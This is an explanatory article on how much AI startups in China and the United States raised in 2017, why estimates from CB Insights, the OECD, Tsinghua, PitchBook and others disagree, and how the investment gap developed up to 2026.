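# The AI race between the United States and China: the 2016–2017 investment figures and the case for and against cooperation

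## What was the claim that China had overtaken the United States in AI funding?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since the late 2010s, officials, investors and journalists have often described them as being in an AI race, in which each side speeds up its development for fear that the other will get ahead. An investment figure became standard evidence for this view. In February 2018 CB Insights, an American research firm that tracks investment in startups, reported that Chinese startups had received 48% of the money invested in AI startups worldwide in 2017, while American startups had received 38%. China had never led before, and people soon cited the figure in a larger argument about whether the two countries should cooperate on AI or compete to lead.

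CB Insights published the finding in its report "Top AI Trends to Watch in 2018". China's 48% share of funding was up from 11.3% the year before, according to Fibre2Fashion's *China is aggressively executing AI vision* (2018), but Chinese startups accounted for only 9% of the individual investments. The United States still had the most AI startups and deals. However, its share of deals fell from 77% in 2013 to 50% in 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*.

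The same article put the world total for 2017 at 15.2 billion dollars, 141% more than in 2016, which implies a 2016 total of about 6.3 billion. Chinese startups raised about 0.7 billion of that, and about 7.3 billion in 2017, ten times as much. American startups raised about 5.8 billion in 2017, slightly more than all countries except China had raised together in 2016, so American funding also grew in the year that China overtook the United States.

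### What the shares count

A startup is a young company, usually not traded on a stock exchange, that aims to grow fast. The word has no legal meaning and no consistent definition, according to Holloway's guide *Understanding Venture Capital*. Startups pay for much of their growth with venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for part ownership. They raise it in funding rounds. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2024), defines a round as a company raising money from investors on the same or similar terms within a specific period. The first is usually a seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on, and the company's value generally rises each time.

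CB Insights reported two percentages for each country. The dollar share is the country's portion of all the money invested in AI startups in a year, and the deal share is its portion of the number of investments. Dividing the dollar share by the deal share gives the size of the country's average deal relative to the world average, which the table shows for 2017. The rest of the world's 13% dollar share comes from The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019), and its deal share is what remains after subtracting those of China and the United States.

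| 2017 | Dollar share | Deal share | Average deal (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 48% | 9% | 5.3 |
| United States | 38% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Rest of the world | 13% | 41% | 0.3 |

On these figures, the average Chinese deal was about seven times as large as the average American one. The ratio is rough because investors do not always disclose the size of a deal, and an undisclosed deal counts toward a country's share of deals but not its share of dollars. Still, a gap that wide means that China's dollar share came from a small number of very large rounds.

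Investors call a single investment of more than 100 million dollars a mega-deal. Because most deals are small, a few mega-deals can greatly change a country's total. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* shows the same skew in 2025, when the average AI deal was worth about 36 million dollars and the median deal 5 million. Peng (2018), in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*, listed the best-known Chinese rounds of 2017. Megvii, a face-recognition company then better known by its product name Face++, raised 460 million dollars in its Series C round. Its competitors SenseTime and CloudWalk raised 410 million and 375 million. Two designers of AI chips, Cambricon and Horizon, raised 100 million each, right at the mega-deal threshold.

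The shares are based on where the startup is, regardless of where the investor is. Peng noted that CB Insights had counted 20 deals in 2017 in which American investors backed Chinese AI startups, double the number for 2016. China's 48% share includes all the money from those deals, even the part that came from the United States.

### What investors called AI in 2017

Most people would agree that the face-recognition and chip companies were AI companies. But the five rounds above come to about 1.4 billion dollars, a fifth of the 7.3 billion that Chinese startups supposedly raised. How much of the rest counts as AI funding depends on how broadly one defines AI.

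CB Insights defined AI companies broadly. Rapp and O'Keefe (2018), in *These 100 Companies Are Leading the Way in A.I*, printed the firm's "AI 100", a list of promising private companies that an algorithm had picked from more than 1,000 candidates. The list includes the driverless-car developer Zoox, the chip designer Cerebras and the speech-recognition company SoundHound. It also includes the consumer lenders Affirm and Upstart, the security company CrowdStrike, an e-sports coaching service and several firms that sell marketing software. All of them used machine learning, software that improves by finding patterns in data, for some important part of their work.

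Bytedance, a Chinese company, had raised 3.1 billion dollars, the most of any company on the list. CB Insights filed it under news and media, and its main product was an app that used machine learning to choose articles for each reader. The seven Chinese startups on the list had raised about 5.3 billion dollars in total, against about 6.5 billion for the 76 American ones. Without Bytedance, the Chinese total falls to 2.2 billion. These amounts cover each company's lifetime, so they don't show how much either country's startups raised in 2017. But they suggest that a country's share of AI funding can depend heavily on whether the analyst counts one popular news app as an AI company.

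Much of the current argument about a race concerns a kind of AI that hardly figured in these data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, where "general" means that the same model can write, program, translate and reason about many subjects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, although since September 2026 the US administration has also used the term for all AI. OpenAI and DeepMind were both working openly towards AGI in 2017, but neither appears in the AI 100. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014.

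### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

The victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo at the board game Go were part of the background to the funding story. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the game's history, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Go originated in China, and many researchers had expected computers to need another decade to master it.

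Two months after the second match, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The document is dated 8 July 2017, which is the date China Justice Observer (2017) uses, but it was released on 20 July, the date given in the introduction to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan was probably not a response to the defeat at Wuzhen, since governments rarely draft a national strategy in eight weeks.

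The State Council aimed for China's AI technology and applications to keep pace with the most advanced in the world by 2020. By 2025, it wanted Chinese researchers to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and China to lead the world in some fields. The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* describes the goal for 2030 as becoming the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation. SHINE's *China eyes AI leadership globally*, published the day after the announcement, reported that the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan (about 22 billion dollars) by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025. The target for 2030 was 1 trillion yuan, with related industries worth ten times as much.

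These sums are targets for the size of an industry, most of which would consist of companies selling things to customers, but readers abroad sometimes mistook them for a government budget. Beijing had never given a clear total for what the state itself would spend, as The Star pointed out in 2019, and many observers assumed that spending would match the government's ambitions. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) also got the date wrong, putting the goal of world leadership five years too early in its headline.

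CB Insights analysts connected the plan to the funding, writing that China was "aggressively executing a thoroughly-designed vision for AI". They also linked national aims to the two fields that had drawn the most attention, saying that face recognition served the government's surveillance plans and home-grown chips challenged an American industry. Some evidence supports this view: Chinese public authorities were important customers for face recognition, and Megvii had gained access to 1.3 billion face records of Chinese citizens, according to Ouyang's (2018) account of the CB Insights report in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms*.

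However, the plan's timing makes it a weak explanation for the 2017 total. It appeared in the second half of July, too late to have prompted any funding round agreed in the first half of the year. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) observed that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set its targets. The plan did not start the boom, though it may have shown investors which way the government was leaning.

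### How the press retold the figure

News coverage repeated China's 48% share of funding more often than its 9% share of deals. MIT Technology Review gave both countries' shares of funding and the fall in the American share of deals, but not China's share of deals, and concluded that the result was another sign that "America could soon be left behind". Peng, writing for the technology site Synced, left out deal shares altogether. Ouyang, in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, rounded 48% up to "nearly 50 percent" but mentioned that the United States still had more startups and more deals. She also cited figures from the same report showing that Chinese patent publications with "artificial intelligence" in the title and abstract had risen from 328 to 641 in a year, while American ones had risen from 108 to 130.

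The Verge's *China overtakes US in AI startup funding* was the most careful of the early accounts. It included the 9% figure and noted that established companies in the United States, such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, were paying for AI chips out of their own funds, which counts of startup funding leave out. It concluded that picking a winner from such numbers was difficult and "probably impossible". But it mistakenly said the United States led in "total funding overall", which contradicts the headline. CB Insights had referred to total equity deals, meaning investments made in exchange for shares.

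Other errors were subtler. Brachmann (2018), in *China Outpaces U.S. in AI Startup Funding, Aims for AI Dominance*, described the United States as losing its lead in "early stage funding", although Megvii's record round was a Series C, which the SEC classes as late-stage. The Star wrote of 38% "funded by the US", confusing the countries that received the money with those that supplied it. Its article appeared in December 2019 but still used the 2017 shares. By CB Insights' count, China's share had dropped to 21% in 2018, as South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* later reported.

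The figures vary slightly between accounts. Some put China's share for 2016 at 11.6% instead of 11.3%, a difference too small to affect the claim. The world total varies more. MIT Technology Review and China Daily reported 15.2 billion dollars, while Peng's article reported "over US$12.5 billion" with the same 48% and 38% shares. Peng cited a CB Insights report called "The State of Artificial Intelligence", so the two totals may come from different publications or from different selections of the same data. None of these articles explains why the percentages match when the totals differ. ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments*, based on the consultancy's own count, put funding for Chinese startups at about 5 billion dollars, which is less than either total implies but still more than American startups received.

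The size of China's lead in dollars depends on the choice of total. Its ten-percentage-point lead was worth about $1.5 billion on the larger total and $1.25 billion on the smaller. Three face-recognition companies, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, together raised $1.245 billion, which is most of the lead on the larger total and nearly all of it on the smaller.

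## Did Chinese AI startups really raise more than American ones in 2017?

Several other organisations estimated how much AI startups raised in 2017, and they disagree about which country was ahead. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, ranked China second. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Society* reports that Chinese startups received 36% of the roughly 16 billion dollars raised worldwide in 2017, up from 3% in 2015. The OECD gave no American share for that year, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Startups in the European Union received 8%, which leaves 56% for the United States and all other countries. From 2011 to mid-2018, countries outside the United States, China and the European Union together received less than 7%. If their share was similar in 2017, American startups raised about half of the world total, or 8 billion dollars, compared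 with 5.8 billion for Chinese startups.

ABI Research found a narrow Chinese lead instead, with 4.9 billion dollars for Chinese startups and 4.4 billion for American ones. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, from the Center for Data Innovation, reports a wider lead of 8.1 billion to 6.2 billion in 2017, but does not put China ahead in 2016 or 2018. Its figures were taken from the CB Insights database in March 2019, so they do not independently confirm what CB Insights had reported a year earlier.

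The highest estimate comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its researchers counted $39.5 billion of AI funding worldwide in 2017, including $27.7 billion, or 70%, for Chinese companies, according to China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding*. They put China's share at 60% for the period from 2013 to early 2018, according to China Daily's *China's AI industry gains momentum*.

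Two more estimates cover China alone. Zero2IPO Capital, a Chinese financial adviser, expected AI financing to grow 70% in 2018, to more than 45 billion yuan, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Financing for AI in China predicted to rise 70pct o-y in 2018* (2018). That implies about 26 billion yuan, or roughly 4 billion dollars, for 2017. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), by analysts at PitchBook, an American company that sells data on private investment, gives a much higher figure for 2017 of 11.5 billion dollars, up from 5.6 billion in 2016.

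The table gives all amounts in billions of dollars, with the original CB Insights figures in the top row. A dash means the source has no figure.

| Source | China 2016 | China 2017 | United States 2017 | World 2016 | World 2017 | Chinese deals 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | 0.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 15.2 | – |
| Center for Data Innovation | – | 8.1 | 6.2 | – | – | – |
| ABI Research | – | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 19 |
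| OECD | – | 5.8 | about 8 | about 8 | 16 | about 60 |
| Tsinghua University | – | 27.7 | – | – | 39.5 | 369 |
| Zero2IPO Capital | – | about 4 | – | – | – | – |
| PitchBook | 5.6 | 11.5 | – | – | – | 932 |

The estimates for China in 2017 differ by a factor of seven. Most of the difference probably comes from which companies the analysts treated as AI companies and how many Chinese deals their databases contained.

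### Deciding what is an AI company

No standard industrial classification exists for companies that develop AI, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, so each analyst has to decide which companies to count. The OECD analysts used Crunchbase, a commercial database of more than 500,000 companies and other organisations. They looked only at companies founded after 2000 and included the 2,436 that Crunchbase places in its "artificial intelligence" category. They then added 689 more by searching the short descriptions of other companies for keywords. These included names for the field or its techniques, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and names for uses, such as "predictive analytics", "autonomous vehicles" and "virtual assistant".

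This method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it includes companies that mention AI without depending on it. The OECD warned that startups might increasingly describe themselves as AI companies because investors were interested. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the British investment firm MMC Ventures examined European companies that Crunchbase lists under AI and found that AI was material to the offerings of only 60% of them. Keywords can also miss companies that do use AI, as Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* notes about a similar dataset.

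CB Insights already used a broad definition of AI in its count for 2016. The largest round it counted was Volkswagen's 300 million dollar investment in Gett, an Israeli ride-hailing app that used algorithms to decide where to send cars (CB Insights, 2017). The count excluded robot makers, which CB Insights analysed separately, but a year later its AI 100 list included UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. CB Insights may have widened its definition between the two years, which would exaggerate the growth in funding, or it may have used different rules for the list and the totals.

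PitchBook's written definition, as quoted by the Center for Data Innovation, sounds stricter. It covers companies "developing technologies that enable computers to autonomously learn, deduce and act". But in practice PitchBook includes much more. Tng and George's list of the largest Chinese AI deals includes one by AVATR Technology, an electric car maker. They also break down the 2017 money by industry: 5.7 billion dollars went to software, 0.7 billion to computer hardware and 0.2 billion to semiconductors. The other 4.9 billion, more than two-fifths of the total, went to AI companies in other industries.

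China Money Network (2018), a firm that tracks Chinese startups, used a much narrower definition in its ranking of the country's top AI companies, considering only private companies whose core business was AI. It excluded Alibaba, Tencent, the ride-hailing company Didi and the news app Toutiao as general technology companies that merely used AI. It also excluded companies that it judged were falsely claiming to be AI companies, and warned that Chinese companies had a record of exaggerating how much money they had raised. Counts of Chinese AI companies also differed widely. Within about a month in the summer of 2018, Tsinghua University counted 1,011 and a Beijing city commission counted 4,040.

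Tsinghua's funding figure is harder to explain, because its researchers apparently used a narrow definition. They classed a company as an AI enterprise if its core business was AI products or services, and found half as many in China as in the United States. But according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI industry gets the most funding, but lags the US*, they also found that companies in Beijing alone had raised more than 250 billion yuan from just over 450 deals between 2015 and early 2018. That is about 38 billion dollars, or some 85 million per deal, which is hard to reach without including large internet companies.

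Some internet companies did raise such sums and linked them to AI. Xie reported in *Venture capital investment in AI doubled to US$12 billion in 2017* that Didi received 4 billion dollars in December 2017, partly to improve its AI, and that the delivery company Meituan announced 4 billion in October for AI and other services. Nio, an electric-car maker whose first model had an AI assistant, raised more than 1 billion in November. These three rounds would make up about a third of Tsinghua's total for China if its researchers counted them in full.

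Other figures also cast doubt on that total. The same Tsinghua study valued China's whole AI market at 3.5 billion dollars in 2017, an eighth of the investment it reported. Investment can exceed sales in a young industry because investors are paying for future sales, but an eightfold gap suggests that the two figures cover different companies. The Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, estimated that Chinese AI companies had raised 27.6 billion dollars in total by 2018, according to Robert, writing for the technology site KrASIA. That is slightly less than Tsinghua's figure for 2017 alone. Tsinghua's 70% is therefore weak evidence that China was ahead, even though it shows the largest lead.

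### Nineteen deals or 932

Even analysts who agreed on a definition would get different totals if their databases covered different deals. ABI Research counted 19 Chinese deals in 2017, worth an average of 258 million dollars. The OECD counted about 60, with an average of 147 million. Tsinghua's 369 deals average about 75 million, and PitchBook's 932 average only 12 million. The average falls as the number of deals rises, which suggests that the databases differ mainly in how many small Chinese deals they include. Small deals are easier to miss because a first investment of 2 million dollars may be reported only in Chinese or not at all, while a round of 400 million makes international news.

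A rough calculation supports this. If PitchBook's data include all of the OECD's Chinese deals, the other 870 or so would total about $5.7 billion, or $6.5 million each. That is close to the $5.5 million average that the OECD found for startups in the European Union, so most of the extra deals could be ordinary small investments.

The difference in coverage was even larger for 2016. In January 2017, CB Insights counted 658 AI deals worldwide for 2016. American startups accounted for 62% of them, followed by British, Israeli and Indian ones. India's share was 3.5%, so China had at most 23 deals. PitchBook now counts 687 Chinese deals for 2016, more than CB Insights found worldwide.

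China's share of deals is at least as uncertain as its share of dollars. It is about 4% in the OECD's data for 2017, 9% in CB Insights' and 31% in Tsinghua's. Small Chinese deals missing from Western databases probably explain part of the gap between China's large share of the money and its small share of the deals.

Some of the contrast remains without the largest deals. When the OECD left out all deals above 100 million dollars, Chinese AI deals in 2017 averaged 26 million, against 8 million for American ones. Chinese startups also raised more per round across all industries, averaging 200 million dollars in the OECD's data against 22 million for American startups. Missing small deals would inflate these Chinese averages too, so the true gap was probably smaller.

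### Undisclosed sums, late entries and grants

In the OECD's data, 26% of AI deals had no disclosed amount. The analysts filled each gap with the average for deals below 10 million dollars in the same country and period, reasoning that large sums usually become public. These estimates made up about 6% of the total value from 2011 to mid-2018. Our World in Data uses a dataset that fills such gaps with the median value of similar deals instead.

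Undisclosed amounts can greatly distort the average deal size while hardly changing the national total. In the OECD's figures for China, 60 deals averaging 147 million dollars would come to 8.8 billion, but the reported total was only 5.8 billion. The average probably covers only the deals of known size, of which there would be about 40. If the analysts entered the other 20 at less than 10 million each, those deals added less than 0.2 billion to the total.

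Databases also keep adding deals after a year ends, as staff find ones they missed. CB Insights first put worldwide AI funding for 2016 at 5 billion dollars, but a year later its figures implied 6.3 billion, about a quarter more. When the Center for Data Innovation searched the database in March 2019, the Chinese total for 2017 had risen from 7.3 to 8.1 billion and the American one from 5.8 to 6.2 billion, which widened China's lead. The OECD cautioned that the delay in recording deals might differ between countries, so a count made soon after the year's end can favour the country whose deals are recorded sooner.

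PitchBook has had more than eight years to add missing deals to its figures. The figures may also have changed because databases generally apply the AI label to companies, not to individual investments. If a company adopts AI and receives the label in 2023, the investments it received in 2017 can then be added to the 2017 total. In early 2018 the accounting firm KPMG put worldwide AI venture capital for 2017 at 12 billion dollars, as Xie reported. PitchBook now lists almost as much for China alone.

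Another difference is the type of money. CB Insights counted equity and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, so its total should exclude grants. In 2017, Guangzhou's city government gave the face-recognition company CloudWalk a 301 million dollar grant, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The 375 million that Peng listed for CloudWalk that year probably includes this grant, which would leave only about 74 million from investors. If CB Insights also included the grant, removing it would reduce China's lead from 1.5 billion dollars to about 1.2 billion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that including acquisitions significantly lowers China's share.

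### What happens without ByteDance

The classification of one company, ByteDance, is enough to change which country leads in the CB Insights data, unlike any of these corrections on its own. ByteDance, the owner of the news app Toutiao, raised about 3 billion dollars in 2017. The OECD identified this as the largest investment in any AI startup that year.

This sensitivity test treats ByteDance as a media company and changes nothing else, to show how much China's share depends on counting it as an AI startup. In the OECD's data, Chinese startups raised 36% of 16 billion dollars, or about 5.8 billion. Removing ByteDance's 3 billion leaves them with 2.8 billion out of a world total of 13 billion, or 21%. The table repeats the calculation for the other sources that have a world total, assuming that each of them counted the full 3 billion.

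| Source | China's share | Without ByteDance | US share | Without ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | 48% | 35% | 38% | 47% |
| ABI Research | 46% | 25% | 41% | 57% |
| OECD | 36% | 21% | about 50% | about 60% |
| Tsinghua University | 70% | 68% | – | – |

Without ByteDance, the United States leads in the CB Insights, ABI Research and Center for Data Innovation data. In the Center for Data Innovation's figures, the Chinese total falls from 8.1 to 5.1 billion dollars, below the American 6.2 billion. Excluding half of ByteDance's money from the CB Insights total, or a sixth of it from ABI Research's, would be enough to put the United States ahead in those datasets.

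The test only applies to CB Insights if the firm counted ByteDance, and it very probably did. ByteDance was on the AI 100 with 3.1 billion dollars in funding, and TechNode reported that CB Insights had named it the best-funded AI startup of the year. *The world is catching up on AI* (2019), an Axios article based on the firm's data, also called it the top-funded AI startup in the world. The 3.1 billion was a lifetime total, but the OECD dated 3 billion to 2017, so nearly all of the money would fall in the disputed year. The Chinese total also includes 5.9 billion dollars beyond the best-known face-recognition and chip rounds, and it is hard to see how CB Insights could have found that much without ByteDance. Still, ByteDance's place on a list of AI companies doesn't prove that CB Insights included the investment in its funding total.

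ABI Research named ByteDance as the best-funded Chinese startup in its study, at more than $3 billion. If ByteDance raised all of that in 2017, it accounted for about three-fifths of the Chinese total.

Whether ByteDance belongs in the data is a matter of judgment. People used Toutiao mainly because of its recommendation software, and the company later became one of China's largest developers of general AI models. But investors in 2017 were buying part of a fast-growing media business, and such businesses spend much of their money attracting users and advertisers. It seems fairest to count only part of the 3 billion dollars as investment in AI, although the databases count everything invested in a company once they label it as AI.

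A fair test would also apply the stricter rule to American companies. The lenders Affirm and Upstart were also on the AI 100, and had raised a combined 1.1 billion dollars since they were founded. Even if they had raised it all in 2017, removing them along with ByteDance would leave American startups ahead in the CB Insights data, with about 4.7 billion dollars to Chinese startups' 4.3 billion. Putting China back in front would take another large exclusion, such as the 1 billion dollars that Ford invested in Argo AI in 2017, if CB Insights counted it. That investment could be excluded because Ford was a carmaker paying for technology it wanted to use, but Argo AI was developing self-driving cars, and few definitions of an AI company would leave it out.

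### Tenfold growth or a doubling

The speed of China's rise attracted as much attention as its lead. By CB Insights' figures, funding for Chinese AI startups grew tenfold in one year, or sixfold excluding ByteDance. By PitchBook's figures, it only doubled.

PitchBook and CB Insights disagree mostly about 2016. PitchBook's Chinese total is eight times as large as CB Insights' for that year, but only 1.6 times as large for 2017. Nearly a third of CB Insights' Chinese total for 2016 came from two companies in the last quarter, when SenseTime raised 120 million dollars and Megvii raised 100 million. If CB Insights missed most of the smaller Chinese deals, as PitchBook's count suggests, then some of the apparent growth in 2017 came from a handful of companies raising rounds too large to miss.

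Worldwide funding roughly doubled or somewhat more than doubled between 2016 and 2017 in the totals from CB Insights, ABI Research, the OECD and KPMG. If Chinese funding also doubled, as it did in PitchBook's data, China's share of the world total would hardly have changed. But combining databases in this way is risky, and there is evidence for a real jump. The OECD later repeated its work with a different database, Preqin, and a definition that covered companies relying "significantly" on AI. It again found that investment in Chinese companies spiked in 2017 and 2018, according to *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*. But this definition was also broad, and more than half of the Chinese money from 2012 to 2020 went to mobility companies and to media, social platforms and marketing.

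### Where the estimates agree

Whichever source one uses, funding for Chinese AI startups had increased substantially by 2017, and China was one of the two main recipients in the world. China and the United States together received about 85% of the money in the OECD's data, 86% in CB Insights' and 87% in ABI Research's. In all three sources, American startups made many more deals than Chinese ones but raised less per deal on average.

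The claim that Chinese startups raised more than American ones is much less secure. The OECD's figures contradict it even with ByteDance included. Figures from CB Insights and ABI Research support it only if ByteDance counts as an AI company. Tsinghua's figures also support it, but they depend on a total that few other estimates come near. PitchBook's Chinese figures can't test the claim without an American total for the same year. The safest reading is that the two countries' startups raised broadly similar amounts in 2017, with the Americans ahead on a narrow definition of AI and the Chinese ahead on some of the broader ones.

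## Do investment shares show which country is ahead in AI?

China's lead in AI startup funding, if it existed at all, lasted a year. ABI Research put China narrowly ahead in 2017, but in 2018 it put American startups back in first place, with 52.3% of the world's AI startup funding. According to ABI Research's *China’s AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check*, Chinese startups raised 7.4 billion dollars that year, up 54%, but American startups raised 9.7 billion, up 120%.

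The gap had widened by 2019. CSET, in *Tracking AI Investment*, counted acquisitions as well as venture capital and other private equity, and found nearly 40 billion dollars of disclosed investment in AI companies worldwide that year. American companies received 25.2 billion of it, or 64%. China came second with 5.4 billion, about 14%, according to *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, a Brookings commentary by Zachary Arnold of CSET. Dividing disclosed value by the number of deals gives about 18 million dollars per deal in both countries, whereas the CB Insights shares for 2017 implied that the average Chinese deal was seven times as large as the American one.

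The most recent full-year figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of an annual series by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It puts private investment in 2025 at 285.9 billion dollars for American AI companies and 12.4 billion for Chinese ones. The American share was 83% of the world total, and the Chinese share was less than 4%.

| Year | Source | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | US total divided by Chinese total |
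|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CB Insights | 5.8 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 2018 | ABI Research | 9.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 2019 | CSET (with acquisitions) | 25.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | Stanford HAI | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |

Each row comes from a different database with its own rules, so the table shows the direction of change more reliably than its speed.

### Why Chinese funding rose and fell

CSET found that investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell back to near its 2015 level. "Near" is generous, since Arnold's figures put 2019 still 71% above 2015. PitchBook's data, which Tng and George published in May 2026, show two peaks instead of one (in billions of dollars):

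| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 16.5 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 10.5 |

CSET shows the decline starting in 2018, while PitchBook and ABI Research show strong growth that year. But CSET and PitchBook both show that Chinese companies raised less in 2019 than at the peak.

Arnold described the boom up to 2017 as part of a wider one in Chinese technology. ABI Research offered several reasons why it weakened. Much of the money had gone into machine vision, and by 2018 companies such as SenseTime and CloudWalk had won most of the customers they could get at home. Abroad, they faced different regulations and market conditions. Chinese factories had cheap labour, so they had less reason than American or European ones to pay for automation. The trade war also made it harder for Chinese companies to get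 American technology. These explanations are plausible, but ABI Research gave them for a year in which, by its own figures, Chinese funding rose by half, so they fit the decline in 2019 better.

The larger fall, after 2021, had more to do with Chinese venture capital in general than with AI. Tng and George blame slower economic growth, tighter money worldwide and geopolitical tension. They put AI at 11.7% of all Chinese venture investment in 2023 and 19.6% in 2025. AI funding grew by a third over those two years, so these shares imply that the whole market shrank from about $67 billion to $54 billion.

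Investors were also finding it harder to get their money back. They usually do so through an "exit", when the startup lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. Exits by Chinese AI companies were worth 75.1 billion dollars in 2021, mostly because the video app Kuaishou listed in Hong Kong, but only 8.3 billion in 2023. The median time from founding or first funding to exit was five to six years in the late 2010s and nearly ten by 2025. Investors who can't sell their stakes have less money to put into other startups and less reason to do so.

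By PitchBook's figures, the departure of foreign investors explains only a small part of the fall in Chinese AI investment after 2021. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9 to 10% of Chinese AI deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, and 3.7% in 2023. If all such deals had disappeared after 2021, the loss would have been about 2.3 billion dollars, but the market fell by 15.5 billion. PitchBook may understate the foreign share, however, because a venture firm based in Beijing can raise its own capital from American pension funds.

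### How solid the gap is

In 2017, which country led depended on whether ByteDance was counted. No single company matters that much in the 2025 figures. OpenAI raised 40 billion dollars in March 2025, more than three times the Chinese total for the year, but without that round the United States would still be ahead by about 20 to 1. Excluding generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) narrows the lead more, to 11 to 1, because it removes 163.6 billion dollars from the American total and 1.5 billion from the Chinese total.

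Missing Chinese deals don't explain the gap either. Stanford's data supplier, Quid, found only 161 newly funded Chinese AI companies in 2025, while PitchBook counted 1,013 Chinese AI deals. Companies and deals are different units, but Quid very probably misses many small Chinese deals, as Western databases did in 2017. Even so, Quid's total for Chinese investment is higher than PitchBook's 10.5 billion dollars. Chinese investment rose 32% in 2025 by Stanford's figures but fell slightly by PitchBook's.

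American AI funding grew again in 2026. Startups of all kinds in the United States raised 515.8 billion dollars in the first three quarters, and *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) put AI's share at 82.7%. That is about 427 billion dollars in nine months, about 50% more than Stanford counted for all of 2025. OpenAI raised 122 billion dollars in March and Anthropic raised 65 billion in May, according to 虎嗅网's *资本即产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Together, these two rounds made up 44% of the nine-month AI total.

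China also had a boom, but estimates of its size vary widely. In KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), one of the firm's Chinese partners says that activity in the first half of the year returned to levels last seen in 2022, with AI a major driver. PitchBook had counted 9.1 billion dollars of Chinese AI deals by 12 April. The Chinese database ITjuzi counted more than 300 billion yuan (44.7 billion dollars) in the first six months, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). Yicai does not define the "AI sector" that this total covers. American AI companies were raising about 17 times as much per month as Chinese ones if PitchBook's Chinese figure is right, and about 6 times as much if ITjuzi's is.

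One Chinese funding round could noticeably change the annual investment figures. In October, Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of general AI models, was raising at least 12 billion dollars with backing from the internet company Tencent. Later that month, China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that the round was close to completion at 15 billion dollars, which is more than the investment Stanford counted for all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

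### Chinese companies list earlier

A company drops out of the private investment data when it lists on a stock exchange, as several of China's leading AI companies have done. In January 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days, together raising 2.4 billion dollars. Peng reported in October that Kling, which makes AI video software, was considering a listing worth 1 billion. OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027, according to 虎嗅网, so everything it raised in 2026 counted as private investment.

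According to Tng and George, companies listed when they did partly because Hong Kong had simplified its approvals for technology companies, geopolitical pressure had made American exchanges less attractive, and an index of Chinese shares in Hong Kong had risen by more than half from its 2024 low. Companies also needed capital, and China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), a summary of a Fortune commentary, describes early listing as a way around the shortage of private capital in China, where state-backed funds prefer more mature startups.

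Data on private investment therefore understate what Chinese AI companies raise, but the stock market listings are too small to close the gap with the United States. Investors valued Zhipu and MiniMax at about 6.6 billion dollars each when they listed, while Anthropic's investors valued it at 965 billion dollars in May.

### What private investment leaves out

The largest omission is what big companies spend on their own AI work, which the McKinsey Global Institute estimated at about 70% of all AI investment in 2016. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, a running tally based on company filings, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at 376.1 billion dollars in 2025 and 496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The 2025 figure is higher than private AI investment worldwide that year. However, the filings do not separate AI from other spending,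 so the totals include warehouses and ordinary data centres. Chinese technology companies also spend heavily, but on a smaller scale. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Adding this spending to private investment would count some money twice. According to 虎嗅网, corporate investors accounted for 87.9% of American AI venture investment by value. Cloud companies often invest in AI developers that in turn sign long contracts for the investors' computing services. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, bought more than 40 billion dollars of shares in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. When a developer spends such an investment on the investor's products, the same money can appear first as startup funding and then as data centre spending.

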